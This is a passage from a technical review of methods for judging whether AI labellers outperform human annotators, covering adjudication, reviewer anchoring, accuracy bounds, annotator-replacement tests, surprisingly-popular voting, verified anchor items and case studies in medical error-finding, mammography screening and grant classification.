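Medical experts found errors in 692 of these sections, and fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, found them in 596. By the experts' decisions, an individual first reader had caught 21% of the errors and GPT-5 had caught 71%.

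GPT-5's apparent quality depended heavily on the choice of reference label. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which all first readers agreed, just 2% of the errors that GPT-5 reported counted as real, because the readers had nearly always agreed that nothing was wrong. After the experts' review, 90% counted as real, and most of these were errors that people had missed.

Part of that 90% comes from the review having examined GPT-5's own reports. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again with the same instructions, typically only 82% of its reported errors counted as real. Nobody had reviewed the errors it reported only in the new runs, so these counted as false alarms wherever the first readers had agreed that nothing was wrong. If a different AI model found real errors that nobody had reviewed, they would be miscounted in the same way. Investigators who want to compare several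 models should therefore pool the errors reported by all of them before the review begins.

These results are more favourable to the machine than the arithmetic for the shared-misconception crowd, probably because the humans overlooked errors rather than sharing a false belief. Two people who skim a long medical answer can easily both miss a wrong dose, but they may recognize the mistake once someone points to it. A reader who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will see nothing wrong even when looking straight at the error.

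The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Two experts judging the same section agreed 81% of the time, two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time, and an expert and a fact-checker agreed about 73% of the time. Corrected for chance, the experts' agreement was close to zero, because they found an error in nearly every section and would have agreed about as often by chance. Cecil and Freedman advise treating each group's judgments as another view of the data, not as the final truth.

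### Whether the machine's answer sways reviewers

Reviewers may side with a machine because it has shown them a real error or because its explanation sounds convincing. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) cites *The LLM Effect* (2024) and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) for the concern that AI suggestions shape both people's judgments and the resulting mix of labels.

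Cecil and Freedman's experts provide some of the best evidence in these reviews, because they judged each section on their own before reading the comments from the first readers and GPT-5. They reported an error in 65% of their judgments before reading the comments and in a further 20% afterwards. The further 20% included 8% in which they had at first seen no error and nearly all of the 12% in which they had said they would need to do some research.

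That is a large change, but it does not measure anchoring, because a comment that names a real mistake should change an expert's mind. The procedure also counted a section as wrong if the expert reported an error at either stage, so reading the comments could add errors but never remove them.

The fact-checkers said they needed research for 35% of their judgments, and in about a quarter of those cases, the evidence they found showed no error. By comparison, only two of the sections that the experts were undecided about ended up without an error. This is weak evidence because the groups differed in training and instructions, but it is what we would expect if some experts accepted comments that a search would have refuted. The experts also upheld more of the first readers' error reports (87%) than the fact-checkers did (75%). Cecil and Freedman suggest that the comments may have influenced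 the experts more.

Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators saw the original label and both models' reasons from the start, so their decisions can't be compared with an earlier judgment of their own. They sided with the models much more often when the models reported a hallucination than when they cleared a summary. Across both collections, one or both models reported a hallucination in 78 summaries that the original label had not marked as hallucinated, and the adjudicators agreed on 72. One or both models cleared 63 summaries that the original label had marked as hallucinated, and the adjudicators agreed on only 28. A specific accusation with a quotation may be more persuasive than a statement that nothing is wrong, and it is also easier to check. The adjudicators may also have been inclined to call any doubtful summary hallucinated.

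Anchoring affects the labels and the estimate of the machine's accuracy differently. Suppose the reviewer in the 1,000-item example accepts the machine's label without thinking in one dispute out of five and judges the rest correctly. The reviewer then wrongly accepts six of the machine's 30 errors, and the machine's score rises from 97% to 97.6%. In the shared-misconception crowd, anchoring would improve the labels. A reviewer who deferred to the machine in half of the disputes would be right in about 53% of all disputes instead of 24%. But the same reviewer would defer just as often to a machine that was usually wrong, so this deference is no evidence that the machine is accurate.

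### Hiding or delaying the machine's label

Investigators can reduce anchoring by hiding where a label came from. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues gave a human reviewer the claim, the source material and the two labels proposed by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and without the models' names. The reviewer chose GPT-5-mini's label in 49% of disputes and Claude's in 40% to 43%. In the remaining 8% to 10%, the reviewer rejected both and supplied another label, so reviewers need that option.

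Hiding the names prevents a reviewer from favouring one company's model, but the reviewer still sees the candidate labels. In a dispute between a person and a machine, the reviewer may also recognise the source from the writing, for example if one label comes with a tidy paragraph of reasons and the other with none. To hide the source, the investigator would have to remove the reasons too, or give each label an explanation in the same format.

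Independent auditors can catch errors that remain after such a review. Two people labelled 300 of Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues' claims by hand, and the benchmark's labels matched their consensus on 90.3%. This kind of audit can also reveal errors that both models made, if it includes undisputed items.

Delaying the machine's label gives stronger protection. Gao and colleagues at the language-learning company Duolingo needed to know what short sentences in eleven languages reveal about the speaker, such as whether the person is a parent or a vegetarian. They drew a sample of labelled sentences, with about two on which the model had disagreed with the old label for every one on which it had agreed. One new annotator per language relabelled the sample without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert then checked random samples and some of the cases in which the model disagreed with the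 new annotator.

Compared with the new labels, the old labels rarely assigned an attribute wrongly but often missed about half of the sentences that should have had it. Some of these omissions were oversights that the model caught. Others reflected new rules, which Gao and colleagues had written with an AI model's help. For the speaker's gender, the old and new labels agreed at a kappa above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Carelessness alone can't explain this difference. If the rules change between the first labels and the review, the investigator can't count every changed label as a human error.

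The four studies also differ in what happens when a dispute remains unsettled:

| Study | When reviewers see the machine's answer | If the dispute remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Atasoy and colleagues | From the start, with its reasons | Majority of five labels |
| Cecil and Freedman | After a first judgment | Leave the section out of the reference |
| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | From the start, without the model's name | One person decides, so no split can arise |
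| Gao and colleagues | After the annotator has chosen a label | Keep the annotator's label |

These rules can unintentionally favour or disadvantage the machine. Atasoy and colleagues' five votes came from the original label, the two models and the two adjudicators. With only two possible labels, the votes of adjudicators who remain split cancel out, and the other three votes decide the outcome. The original label is therefore overturned whenever both models oppose it. The rule could have affected at most 22 of the 141 disputes, since the adjudicators agreed on the rest before any discussion. Gao and colleagues' rule favours the annotator, whose label stands unless there is clear evidence against it. Leaving out unsettled items favours neither side directly, but it removes the hardest items and probably makes both humans and models look more accurate.

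Hiding the machine's answer completely also has a drawback. A reviewer who never sees the machine's reasons can't learn from them that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, and may repeat the misconception. It is better to record the reviewer's own label first, then show the reasons for both labels and record any change. The machine's explanation can't have influenced the reviewer's first label, so that label can be used to estimate the machine's accuracy. The second label can benefit from facts the reviewer didn't know.

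The investigator can also measure how easily the machine's explanations persuade reviewers. The machine writes an equally detailed argument for the wrong label on a random sample of items with known answers. If reviewers accept these arguments almost as often as arguments for the right label, their agreement with the machine in real disputes is weak evidence that the machine is correct.

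## Testing the machine without an answer key

Adjudication takes time, and the reviewers may share the annotators' misconceptions. Researchers have proposed three procedures that need neither reviewers nor verified labels. Two of them use only the votes, so they cannot distinguish the shared-misconception crowd from a crowd of 90% accurate humans and a 77% accurate machine, which produces exactly the same votes. If the better machine passed such a test, the worse one would too. The third procedure avoids this limit by asking the annotators an extra question.

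### Bounds on the two accuracies

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) calculate the highest accuracy the average human could have and the lowest accuracy the machine could have. If the machine's minimum is above the average human's maximum, the machine must be more accurate than the average human, which is what they mean by "superhuman".

The human bound assumes that when one annotator is right about an item, the others are at least as likely to be right about it as usual. Independent errors satisfy this, and so do errors that fall on the same items. Two annotators with accuracies p and q are then both right on at least a share pq of the items. They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is also at least pq. Averaging over all pairs of humans gives

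average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

The average includes each human paired with themselves, with an agreement of 100%.

The machine's bound assumes that when the humans' combined label is wrong, the machine is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. With two labels, this means that the machine is right on at least half of the items that the human majority gets wrong. The machine agrees with the majority when both are right and when both give the same wrong label. Under the assumption, the shared wrong labels are no more common than the items on which only the machine is right. Therefore

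machine's accuracy ≥ machine's agreement with the human majority

Five humans form 25 pairs if we count both orders and the five self-pairings. The table applies the test to the two crowds.

| | Independent-errors crowd | Shared-misconception crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two different humans | 61.5% | 82% |
| Average over all 25 pairs | 69.2% | 85.6% |
| Upper bound for the average human | 0.83 | 0.93 |
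| Lower bound for the machine | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The test succeeds in the independent-errors crowd but is inconclusive in the shared-misconception crowd, even though the machine is equally good there and both assumptions hold. The bounds are still correct in the second crowd, since 74% is below the upper bound of 93% and 95% is above the lower bound of 77%, but they are too loose to separate the machine from the humans.

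Even where the test succeeds, the margin is narrow. The machine's true accuracy is 21 percentage points higher than the average human's, but the bounds are only 1.5 points apart. Xu and colleagues also give a formula for the confidence that a finite sample justifies, under which 95% confidence would take about 20,000 items. Recruiting more humans helps if their errors are independent. With three humans, the upper bound on average human accuracy would be 0.86 and the lower bound on machine accuracy would be 0.80, so the test would fail. With 25, the bounds would be 0.79 and 0.95, and it would pass. In the shared-misconception crowd, the bounds would be 0.91 and 0.77 even with 25 humans, so the test would still fail.

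Passing the test also doesn't show that the machine is right in a particular dispute. The machine in the independent-errors crowd is more accurate than the average human, but when all five humans oppose it, they are right 91% of the time.

### Shapes, colours and sentences

Xu and colleagues first tried the test on tasks with known answers. They generated 100 images of 20 to 40 objects for each of two tasks, and asked ten Mechanical Turk workers to name the most common colour in one task and the most common shape in the other. The average worker was right on 83.6% of the colour images and 54.2% of the shape images. The human assumption held in both tasks. When one worker was right, another was also right 85.0% of the time for colour and 58.6% for shape.

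The machines were object detectors trained on 512 or 128 generated images. Both detectors were right on all the colour images that the combined human label got wrong. On the shape images that the combined label got wrong, the stronger detector was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. The machine assumption therefore held as well, though the shape percentages probably come from only about 19 images. The stronger detector passed the test once there were more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes.

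They then applied the test to published results on two language tasks. The first was to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and the second was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two language models from 2020 passed. StructBERT's lower bound on the first task was 0.971, against an upper bound of 0.960 for the average human. SemBERT's lower bound on the second was 0.919, against a human upper bound of 0.904. No model passed on a version of the first task with five grades of sentiment.

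The reported confidence was 62% for StructBERT and 99.99% for SemBERT. These figures leave out the self-pairings, which lowers the bound on human accuracy, and the proof does not cover this lower bound. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right half the time, they agree on half the items. Leaving out the self-pairings then gives a bound of 0.71, less than their true average accuracy of 0.75. With the proven bound, the same formula gives SemBERT a confidence of about 70% and StructBERT none.

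The machine assumption is also harder to defend on the language tasks. The detectors presumably learned from the true colours and shapes, while the language models learned from human labels and could have picked up the humans' shared mistakes. Xu and colleagues mention a finding from 1970 that a model trained to imitate experts can outperform them. Imitation can remove each expert's lapses, but there is no reason to expect it to remove a mistake that most of them make.

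If the assumption fails, the test can certify a machine that is worse than the humans. For example, the 72% accurate machine shares the humans' misconceptions and gets every misleading item wrong. With 25 humans from the shared-misconception crowd, it would agree with their majority on 92% of items. The upper bound for the average human would be 0.91, so the machine would pass. The votes do not show this failure, so Xu and colleagues recommend checking both assumptions on a small set of verified labels.

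### Could the machine replace one of the humans?

The alternative annotator test has a different purpose. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for researchers who want to know whether an AI model can stand in for a human annotator. It needs at least three humans and typically 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one human.
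2. On each item, compare how many of the remaining humans agree with the machine and how many agree with the human left out. Whichever has more agreement is closer to the group.
3. Test whether the machine is at least as close as the omitted human significantly more often than the reverse, after subtracting a margin ε from the human's figure because machine labels are cheaper.
4. Repeat for every human, with a correction for running several tests. The machine passes if it wins against at least half of them.

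Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The test assumes that the remaining humans' labels are a good substitute for the true ones.

In the independent-errors crowd, the machine is closer to the remaining four humans on 18% of items, the omitted human is closer on 4%, and they tie on the rest. The machine therefore passes easily. In the shared-misconception crowd, the machine is closer on 7% and the human on 20%. The gap of 12 points exceeds the margin for crowd workers, so the machine fails however many items they label. It would pass with the margin for experts and a few hundred items, but only because of the allowance for cost.

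A machine that is right where the humans are wrong loses those comparisons, because the remaining humans are wrong too. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible machine under their test reproduces the human majority. In the shared-misconception crowd, such a machine would be 79.5% accurate, yet it would be at least as close to the group as the omitted human on 100% of items. A machine that was always correct would meet that standard on only 83% of items.

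On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six AI models passed the test with at least one prompt. One of these passes shows that matching how often the experts give the top score can help a model pass. In the SummEval dataset, three experts rated summaries for consistency with the source article, and 89% of their ratings were the top score. Only a small Mistral model gave top scores about as often, and it passed on consistency even though its ratings across the whole dataset barely correlated with the experts'. Most of the other models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and failed. They were probably too harsh overall, but some of their lower scores may have been deserved, because Atasoy and colleagues found errors in some summaries that all three experts had given the top score.

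*AltRA-Test* removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws three human votes per item, replaces one with the machine's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. The machine passes if alpha falls by no more than a tenth of 1 minus the humans' alpha. In the independent-errors crowd, the swap raises alpha from 0.23 to 0.36, so the machine passes. In the shared-misconception crowd, it lowers alpha from 0.64 to 0.50, which is more than the permitted fall of 0.036, so the machine fails. A machine that made no errors would also fail there, because it would lower alpha to 0.53.

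The experiments paired 18 AI models with data sets, and the models passed in 35% of the 201 pairings, or 47% when each used its best prompt. One set of photographs had separate reference labels, and the average human was 94% accurate against them. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right. But in a simulation where annotators formed two groups with different answers, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed if the larger group dominated.

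None of this is a flaw if the goal is to replace a typical annotator. To check instead whether a model outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues adapt the test to use known correct answers and set ε to zero.

### Asking what other people will answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes the third procedure. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. It needs only one question, whereas the Dawid-Skene model needs many items to estimate each person's accuracy.

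The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because the city is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% say yes given that it isn't. People know these two percentages but not which one applies, so they predict a "yes" vote somewhere between them. The actual "yes" vote is 67%, at the bottom of that range, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" wins because it gets more.

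Prelec and colleagues compare this with an idealized question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. They chose the numbers so that both questions have identical votes and confidence.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes share that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
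| Yes share that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

No rule based on votes and confidence could answer both questions correctly. The shared-misconception crowd and the crowd with the 77% accurate machine present the same problem, because their votes are identical but their true labels differ. Predictions are a new kind of evidence that could distinguish them.

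The experiments covered 490 yes-or-no items: US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions diagnosed by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than the majority vote overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals. With the artworks, it corrected for respondents' reluctance to name high prices. An art professional looking at a $100,000 work had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, and the majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

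The method made only 14% fewer errors on the general knowledge questions, the only ones given to Mechanical Turk workers. On 81% of those questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which left little room to overturn a majority. This result is discouraging for annotation projects, which often recruit from the same service.

### One machine as the informed minority

The method works on the Philadelphia question because the people who know about Harrisburg also expect to be outvoted. For example, a large crowd might judge two claims, with 90% of people accepting each one. The first is that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Those who accept it predict that 95% of the crowd will accept it. The other 10% know about Canberra but expect most people not to, so they predict 90%. The average prediction is 94.5%, but only 90% accept the claim, so the method chooses "false".

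The second claim is true and not misleading. Those who accept it again predict that 95% will accept it, but the 10% who reject it are mistaken and expect most people to reject it too. If they predict that only 10% will accept it, the average prediction is 86.5%, which is below the actual 90%, so "true" wins. The votes on the two claims are identical, but the predictions differ because only informed dissenters expect to be in the minority.

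One machine cannot supply such a minority. Suppose the humans in the shared-misconception crowd reject the popular answer only through random lapses, so the machine is the only informed annotator. All six annotators know which answer is popular, and on average they predict that it will get slightly under 90% of the votes. The method therefore selects it only if all six vote for it. When the machine alone rejects the claim about Sydney, the popular answer gets five votes out of six, or 83%, and the method correctly selects the machine's answer. But the popular answer also gets 83% when one human slips on an ordinary claim, and the method then selects that human's wrong answer. The method is right on only 64% of items, compared with 79.5% for the human majority.

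Adding humans further reduces the machine's influence, because one vote in a thousand hardly changes the result. Prelec and colleagues' method guarantees the best answer that the available evidence supports, but only for large crowds in which the correct answer gets more votes than it would if it were false. That guarantee doesn't cover this example, because the humans give the popular answer 90% of their votes whether or not it is true.

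The method does not help the machine in the independent-errors crowd either. When the machine agrees with two humans against the other three, each answer gets three votes. The machine is more confident in its answer than the humans are in theirs, so it predicts a larger share of the votes for its answer. This raises the average prediction for that answer to about 52%, above the actual 50%, so the method rejects it. The method therefore always returns the human majority's label, which is right on 88.6% of items.

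### Panels of AI models

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to panels of AI models. The method uses answers to many questions to calculate how often one model chooses an answer when another model has chosen it. It uses these rates, rather than predictions from the models themselves, to estimate the expected support for each answer, which can then be compared with the actual votes.

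They prove that when the models' answers are conditionally independent and every model is at least as good as guessing, this version of the surprisingly popular method gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than majority vote does. The method corrects for crowds that are often wrong together, which they argue is less of a problem with AI models because the models are accurate enough. Their alternative, *inverse surprising popularity*, predicts each model's answer from what the others did not choose. An answer wins if it gets more votes than it would be expected to get had the other models answered differently.

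When there are two equally common labels, both calculations reduce to weighted votes. Let c be an annotator's agreement with each of the others, measured by the average product from the three-annotator formula, then averaged over those others. The surprisingly popular method gives the annotator a weight of 1 − c, so it discounts annotators who agree with the rest. The inverse method gives a weight of 1 + c, so it favours them. The table shows both methods applied to the worked crowds.

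| Crowd | Method | Human's weight | Machine's weight | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Surprisingly popular | 0.73 | 0.57 | 88.6% |
| Independent errors | Inverse | 1.27 | 1.43 | 96.3% |
| Shared misconception | Surprisingly popular | 0.40 | 0.57 | 81.2% |
| Shared misconception | Inverse | 1.60 | 1.43 | 79.5% |

The inverse method matches the best possible result in the independent-errors crowd, where agreement indicates accuracy. In the shared-misconception crowd, agreement mostly reflects the common mistake, and the method returns the human majority's label. The surprisingly popular version does slightly better there but still falls far below the machine's own 95%.

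Ai and colleagues tested the inverse method on four AI models from different families. They also tried a vote with log-odds weights, as in the one-coin model, and estimated the AI models' accuracies from their agreement with one another. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse method | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is preferred (UltraFeedback) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
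| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Which mothers will leave a health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over the majority vote are consistent but small. All three methods were usually wrong on exam questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 17% of these questions, the inverse method on 19% and the weighted vote on 25%.

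Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They put yes-or-no questions to five open AI models, 25 times each, and asked the models to predict how other language models would answer. They compared the majority vote, two methods based on the models' stated confidence, one based on predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular method. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer.

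The models predicted one another's answers better than they identified the correct ones. On 35 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert-level questions, reversing the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Reversal did no better than chance on the other sets, so it is useful only to someone who already knows that the models are mostly wrong. It flips the chosen answer and is unrelated to Ai and colleagues' inverse method. According to an appendix, the original method made large gains on the expert questions, but in the paper's own results it was right only 8% to 29% of the time for individual models, about as often as the majority vote.

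The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Ai and colleagues mainly compared their methods with the majority vote. They used one answer per model on tasks where the strong models were usually right, and they had enough questions to estimate how each model's answers related to the others'. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared their methods with single answers, relied heavily on repeated runs, and included forecasting questions on which every method performed at chance. They had at most 100 questions per set, so they could easily have missed gains of one or two percentage points, about the size of the gains Ai and colleagues found.

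Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using a model's predictions to decide which answers need checking. If a model rejects the claim about Sydney but predicts that most people will accept it, the claim may be a common misconception. That gives an investigator a reason to look up the answer even when every human agrees, though it doesn't prove that the model is right.

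## Settling disputes with verified items

A verified label is an answer that an investigator has looked up. A few verified labels can settle a question that thousands of votes leave open, provided that the investigator picks the items at random and uses a method that keeps the votes from outweighing the verified labels.

### What counts as verification

A verified label rests on evidence that doesn't depend on what the annotators believe, such as a biopsy. A forecast is checked against whether the event happens, and a prognosis against what later happens to the patient. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a mathematical argument, and running a program shows whether it sorts a list.

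An expert's opinion may be very accurate and still not count as verification, because the expert may share the annotators' errors. A senior radiologist looks at the same image as the other radiologists and probably learned from the same textbooks. A pathologist who examines a biopsy also gives an opinion, but bases it on tissue instead of the image, so there is little reason to expect mistakes on the same patches. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* describes a more doubtful gold standard. Evaluations of malaria tests use expert microscopy, although the accuracy of the individual microscopist is usually unknown.

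Other kinds of verification have gaps too. A proof checker confirms a formal statement, which may not match what the mathematician meant. Running a program tests it only on the inputs someone tried, and if the same AI model wrote both the program and the tests, one misunderstanding could affect both.

### Cancers found between screenings

A radiologist's "no" is harder to verify than a "yes", since doctors do not take biopsies from women who appear healthy. Screening studies instead wait to see whether cancer appears later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to one of two procedures in 2021 and 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk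 images to two, and highlighted suspicious findings.

Early results showed a 44% lower reading workload and 29% more cancers detected, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). These results did not measure how many cancers each procedure missed, so the researchers had to count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one.

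| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but that difference could be due to chance. The higher sensitivity is better established, though this kind of verification can miss cancers. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Without AI support, most of the additional cancers would presumably have surfaced after the two years of follow-up, or never. A cancer that stays hidden for two years counts as a correct "no", so the control group's measured sensitivity of 73.8% is probably too high. If that group had as many cancers as the AI-supported group (420), its sensitivity was only about 62%.

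Radiologists made the decisions in both groups, so the trial does not show who was right when the program and the radiologists disagreed. Old images with known outcomes are better for settling this. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* ran a commercial AI system on Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018 and compared its results with a reference of either tissue-proven cancer or two cancer-free years. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites findings that one such program correctly classifies about half of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening had missed.

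In those cases the program was right and the radiologists were wrong, but it may still be wrong in most of its disputes with them. At the control group's rate, half of the interval cancers comes to about 0.9 per 1,000 women. If the program also raised a false alarm for 2% of the women whom radiologists had cleared, or 20 per 1,000, it would be right in about one dispute in 24. Whether to recall all of these women depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to alarm a healthy woman.

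### How many disputes to verify

When there are only two possible labels, the machine is more accurate than the human majority exactly when it is right in more than half of their disputes, because the items on which they agree affect both scores equally. An investigator who only wants to know which is more accurate can therefore verify a random sample of the disputes.

If the sample has 20 disputes and each side is equally likely to be right, the machine will be right in 15 or more about 2% of the time. Being right in 15 is therefore fairly strong evidence that the machine is more accurate. The table shows what to expect in the two worked crowds and in the crowd with 90% accurate humans and a 77% accurate machine. The votes in that last crowd are identical to those in the shared-misconception crowd.

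| Crowd | Disputes the machine wins | Expected wins in 20 | Chance of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misconception | 83% | 16.6 | 89% |
| Independent errors | 71% | 14.2 | 46% |
| 90% accurate humans, 77% accurate machine | 3% | 0.6 | practically zero |

The independent-errors crowd needs about 60 disputes to have nearly the same chance of a clear result as the shared-misconception crowd has with 20. Telling the first crowd from the third takes even fewer disputes. The machine's label is correct in three disputes in a row 57% of the time in the first crowd and about once in 45,000 times in the third.

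The investigator has to verify a random sample of the disputes, because results from only those that are easy to look up may not apply to the rest. For example, a machine could be more accurate than people on capital cities but less accurate on local customs.

The overall result can also hide differences between kinds of dispute. In the independent-errors crowd, the machine wins most disputes but loses 91% of those in which all five humans oppose it. These are only about 8% of its disputes, so a sample of 20 would contain one or two. To learn whether to overrule unanimous humans, an investigator should sample those disputes separately.

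To estimate how accurate the machine is, and not just whether it is better, the investigator must also verify some agreed items, since both sides can be wrong together. In the shared-misconception crowd, disputes make up 23.5% of items. Suppose the machine wins 17 of 20 sampled disputes, and 59 of 60 sampled agreed labels are correct. Weighting each result by its share of the items gives

machine's accuracy = 0.235 × 17/20 + 0.765 × 59/60 = 95%

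The margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. The same calculation with 3/20 in place of 17/20 gives an accuracy of 79% for the human majority. With eighty verified items, both estimates are close to the true accuracies.

### Putting verified items into the model

An investigator can use verified items, often called *anchors*, in three ways. One is to fix their classes during EM, so that the probability Tᵢₖ stays at 1 for the verified class. Another is to calculate starting confusion matrices from them and then run EM as usual. The third is to skip EM and train a model to predict the verified label from the votes.

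Starting values have the least effect. In the shared-misconception crowd, EM abandoned even the true accuracies within two passes.

Fixing the classes of verified items has a lasting effect, but the other items can outweigh it. In that crowd, each unverified item makes the wrong accuracies (90% for humans and 77% for the machine) about 1.7 times as probable, on average, relative to the true ones. A randomly chosen verified item shifts the ratio toward the true accuracies by a factor of about 1.9. This is only slightly stronger, so verifying 100 of 10,000 items would raise the machine's estimated accuracy only from 77.0% to about 77.2%. The investigator would have to verify about 4,400 items before the true accuracies became more probable than the wrong ones. Even then, the model would treat the humans' shared mistakes as independent evidence.

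If the model can represent misleading items, however, it can explain the votes equally well with either the true label or the human consensus as the latent class. Only the verified items can then distinguish the two explanations. A verified dispute in which the machine is right is about 30 times as probable if the latent class is the true label, and one in which the humans are right is nearly six times as probable if it is the human consensus. A handful of verified disputes is therefore enough, however many unverified items there are. Verified items can also show whether a solution or its mirror image is correct.

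Verified items are less effective when the annotators are poor. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, fitted a latent-class model to repeated answers from AI models that judged whether a response matched a reference answer, allowing for correlation between the repeated answers. When the AI models accepted correct responses more often than wrong ones, revealing the labels of 10% of items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct responses from 12 percentage points to 3. Revealing labels did not help the latent-class model tell which responses were correct. With 5% of labels revealed and an AI model only slightly better than guessing, six of 15 fits ranked the items in reverse order. Giving the verified items extra weight made the intervals narrower without making the estimates more accurate.

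Anchors can reduce accuracy if they all come from disputes. *IFRS Compliance Verification* had analysts label 8,837 pairs of accounting rules and company disclosures on which three AI models disagreed. It fixed some of these labels as anchors while using EM to adjust how far to trust each model's stated probabilities. The weighted F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, stayed at 67% with 100 to 1,000 labels fixed, but fell to 58% with 2,000 and 51% with 5,000. The paper attributes the drop to the choice of anchors, which pulled the estimates towards the hardest cases, and concludes that the anchors should have included items on which the models agreed.

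Training a separate model keeps anchors from having to compete with unverified items. In the shared-misconception crowd, 100 random anchors would include about 23 disputes, and the machine would be right in about 19 of them. A model that learned only to choose the machine's label in disputes would be right on 95% of all items. *IFRS Compliance Verification* also trained such a model, which scored 81.7%, compared with 67.1% for the Dawid-Skene model and 71.3% for the best single AI model. Most of the gain came from including the documents in the model's input, since versions that used only the AI models' answers and probabilities reached about 73%. But these scores measure agreement with the analysts' labels, and usually only one analyst labelled each pair. On a subset that several analysts labelled, two of them agreed only 66% of the time.

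### Counting research grants

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of anchored and unanchored models. American foundations and charities describe the purpose of each grant on their tax returns, often in a few words such as "General support" or "Cancer research". Koomullil wanted to know how much of the grant money universities received was for research. The data covered $126.4 billion in grants, described in 121,070 distinct texts. Three AI models and a rule-based program labelled every text as research, not research or unclear.

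Three people also read a sample of 651 texts under the same written rules, without seeing the machines' labels. They agreed on whether the text described research in 77% of cases, and discussed the other 152 texts until they agreed. The resulting reference labels are human judgments, not verified labels, because nobody checked how a university spent its grant. Koomullil defines the goal as the label that this procedure would give, which may be the only correct label a two-word description can have.

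Koomullil warns that the unanchored model "recovers at best the readers' consensus" (the readers are the four machines). The table compares it with three models anchored to the human sample. *Log-loss* penalizes probabilities far from the reference label, and the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. The *ranking score* (AUC) is 1 if every research text receives a higher probability than every non-research text, and 0.5 for guessing. Both measures give more weight to texts that cover more money.

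| Model | Log-loss | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene, without human labels | 0.238 | 0.990 |
| Dawid-Skene, adjusted to the human sample | 0.081 | 0.987 |
| All four machines and features of the text | 0.082 | 0.991 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and features of the text | 0.090 | 0.988 |

Anchoring cut the log-loss by about two thirds but hardly changed the ranking of the texts, which the Dawid-Skene model already had nearly right. That model's main fault was overconfidence. Simply replacing its probabilities with ones that matched how often the human label was "research" worked as well as a model with 58 features. The sample was too small to show whether four machines were better than one.

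This problem is milder than the one in the shared-misconception crowd, where the consensus ranks many items in the wrong order. An adjustment that keeps the model's order can make its probabilities better calibrated there, but it cannot rank the machine's answer first.

The study also shows how much an AI model's apparent errors depend on who provides the reference labels. All three AI models differed from the final human label on 25 of the 651 texts, or 3.8%, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent. They all differed from the first reader's label on 59 texts, and on 47 of those, at least one of the other two readers had given the AI models' answer. An investigator with only the first reader's labels would have counted all 59 as shared errors.

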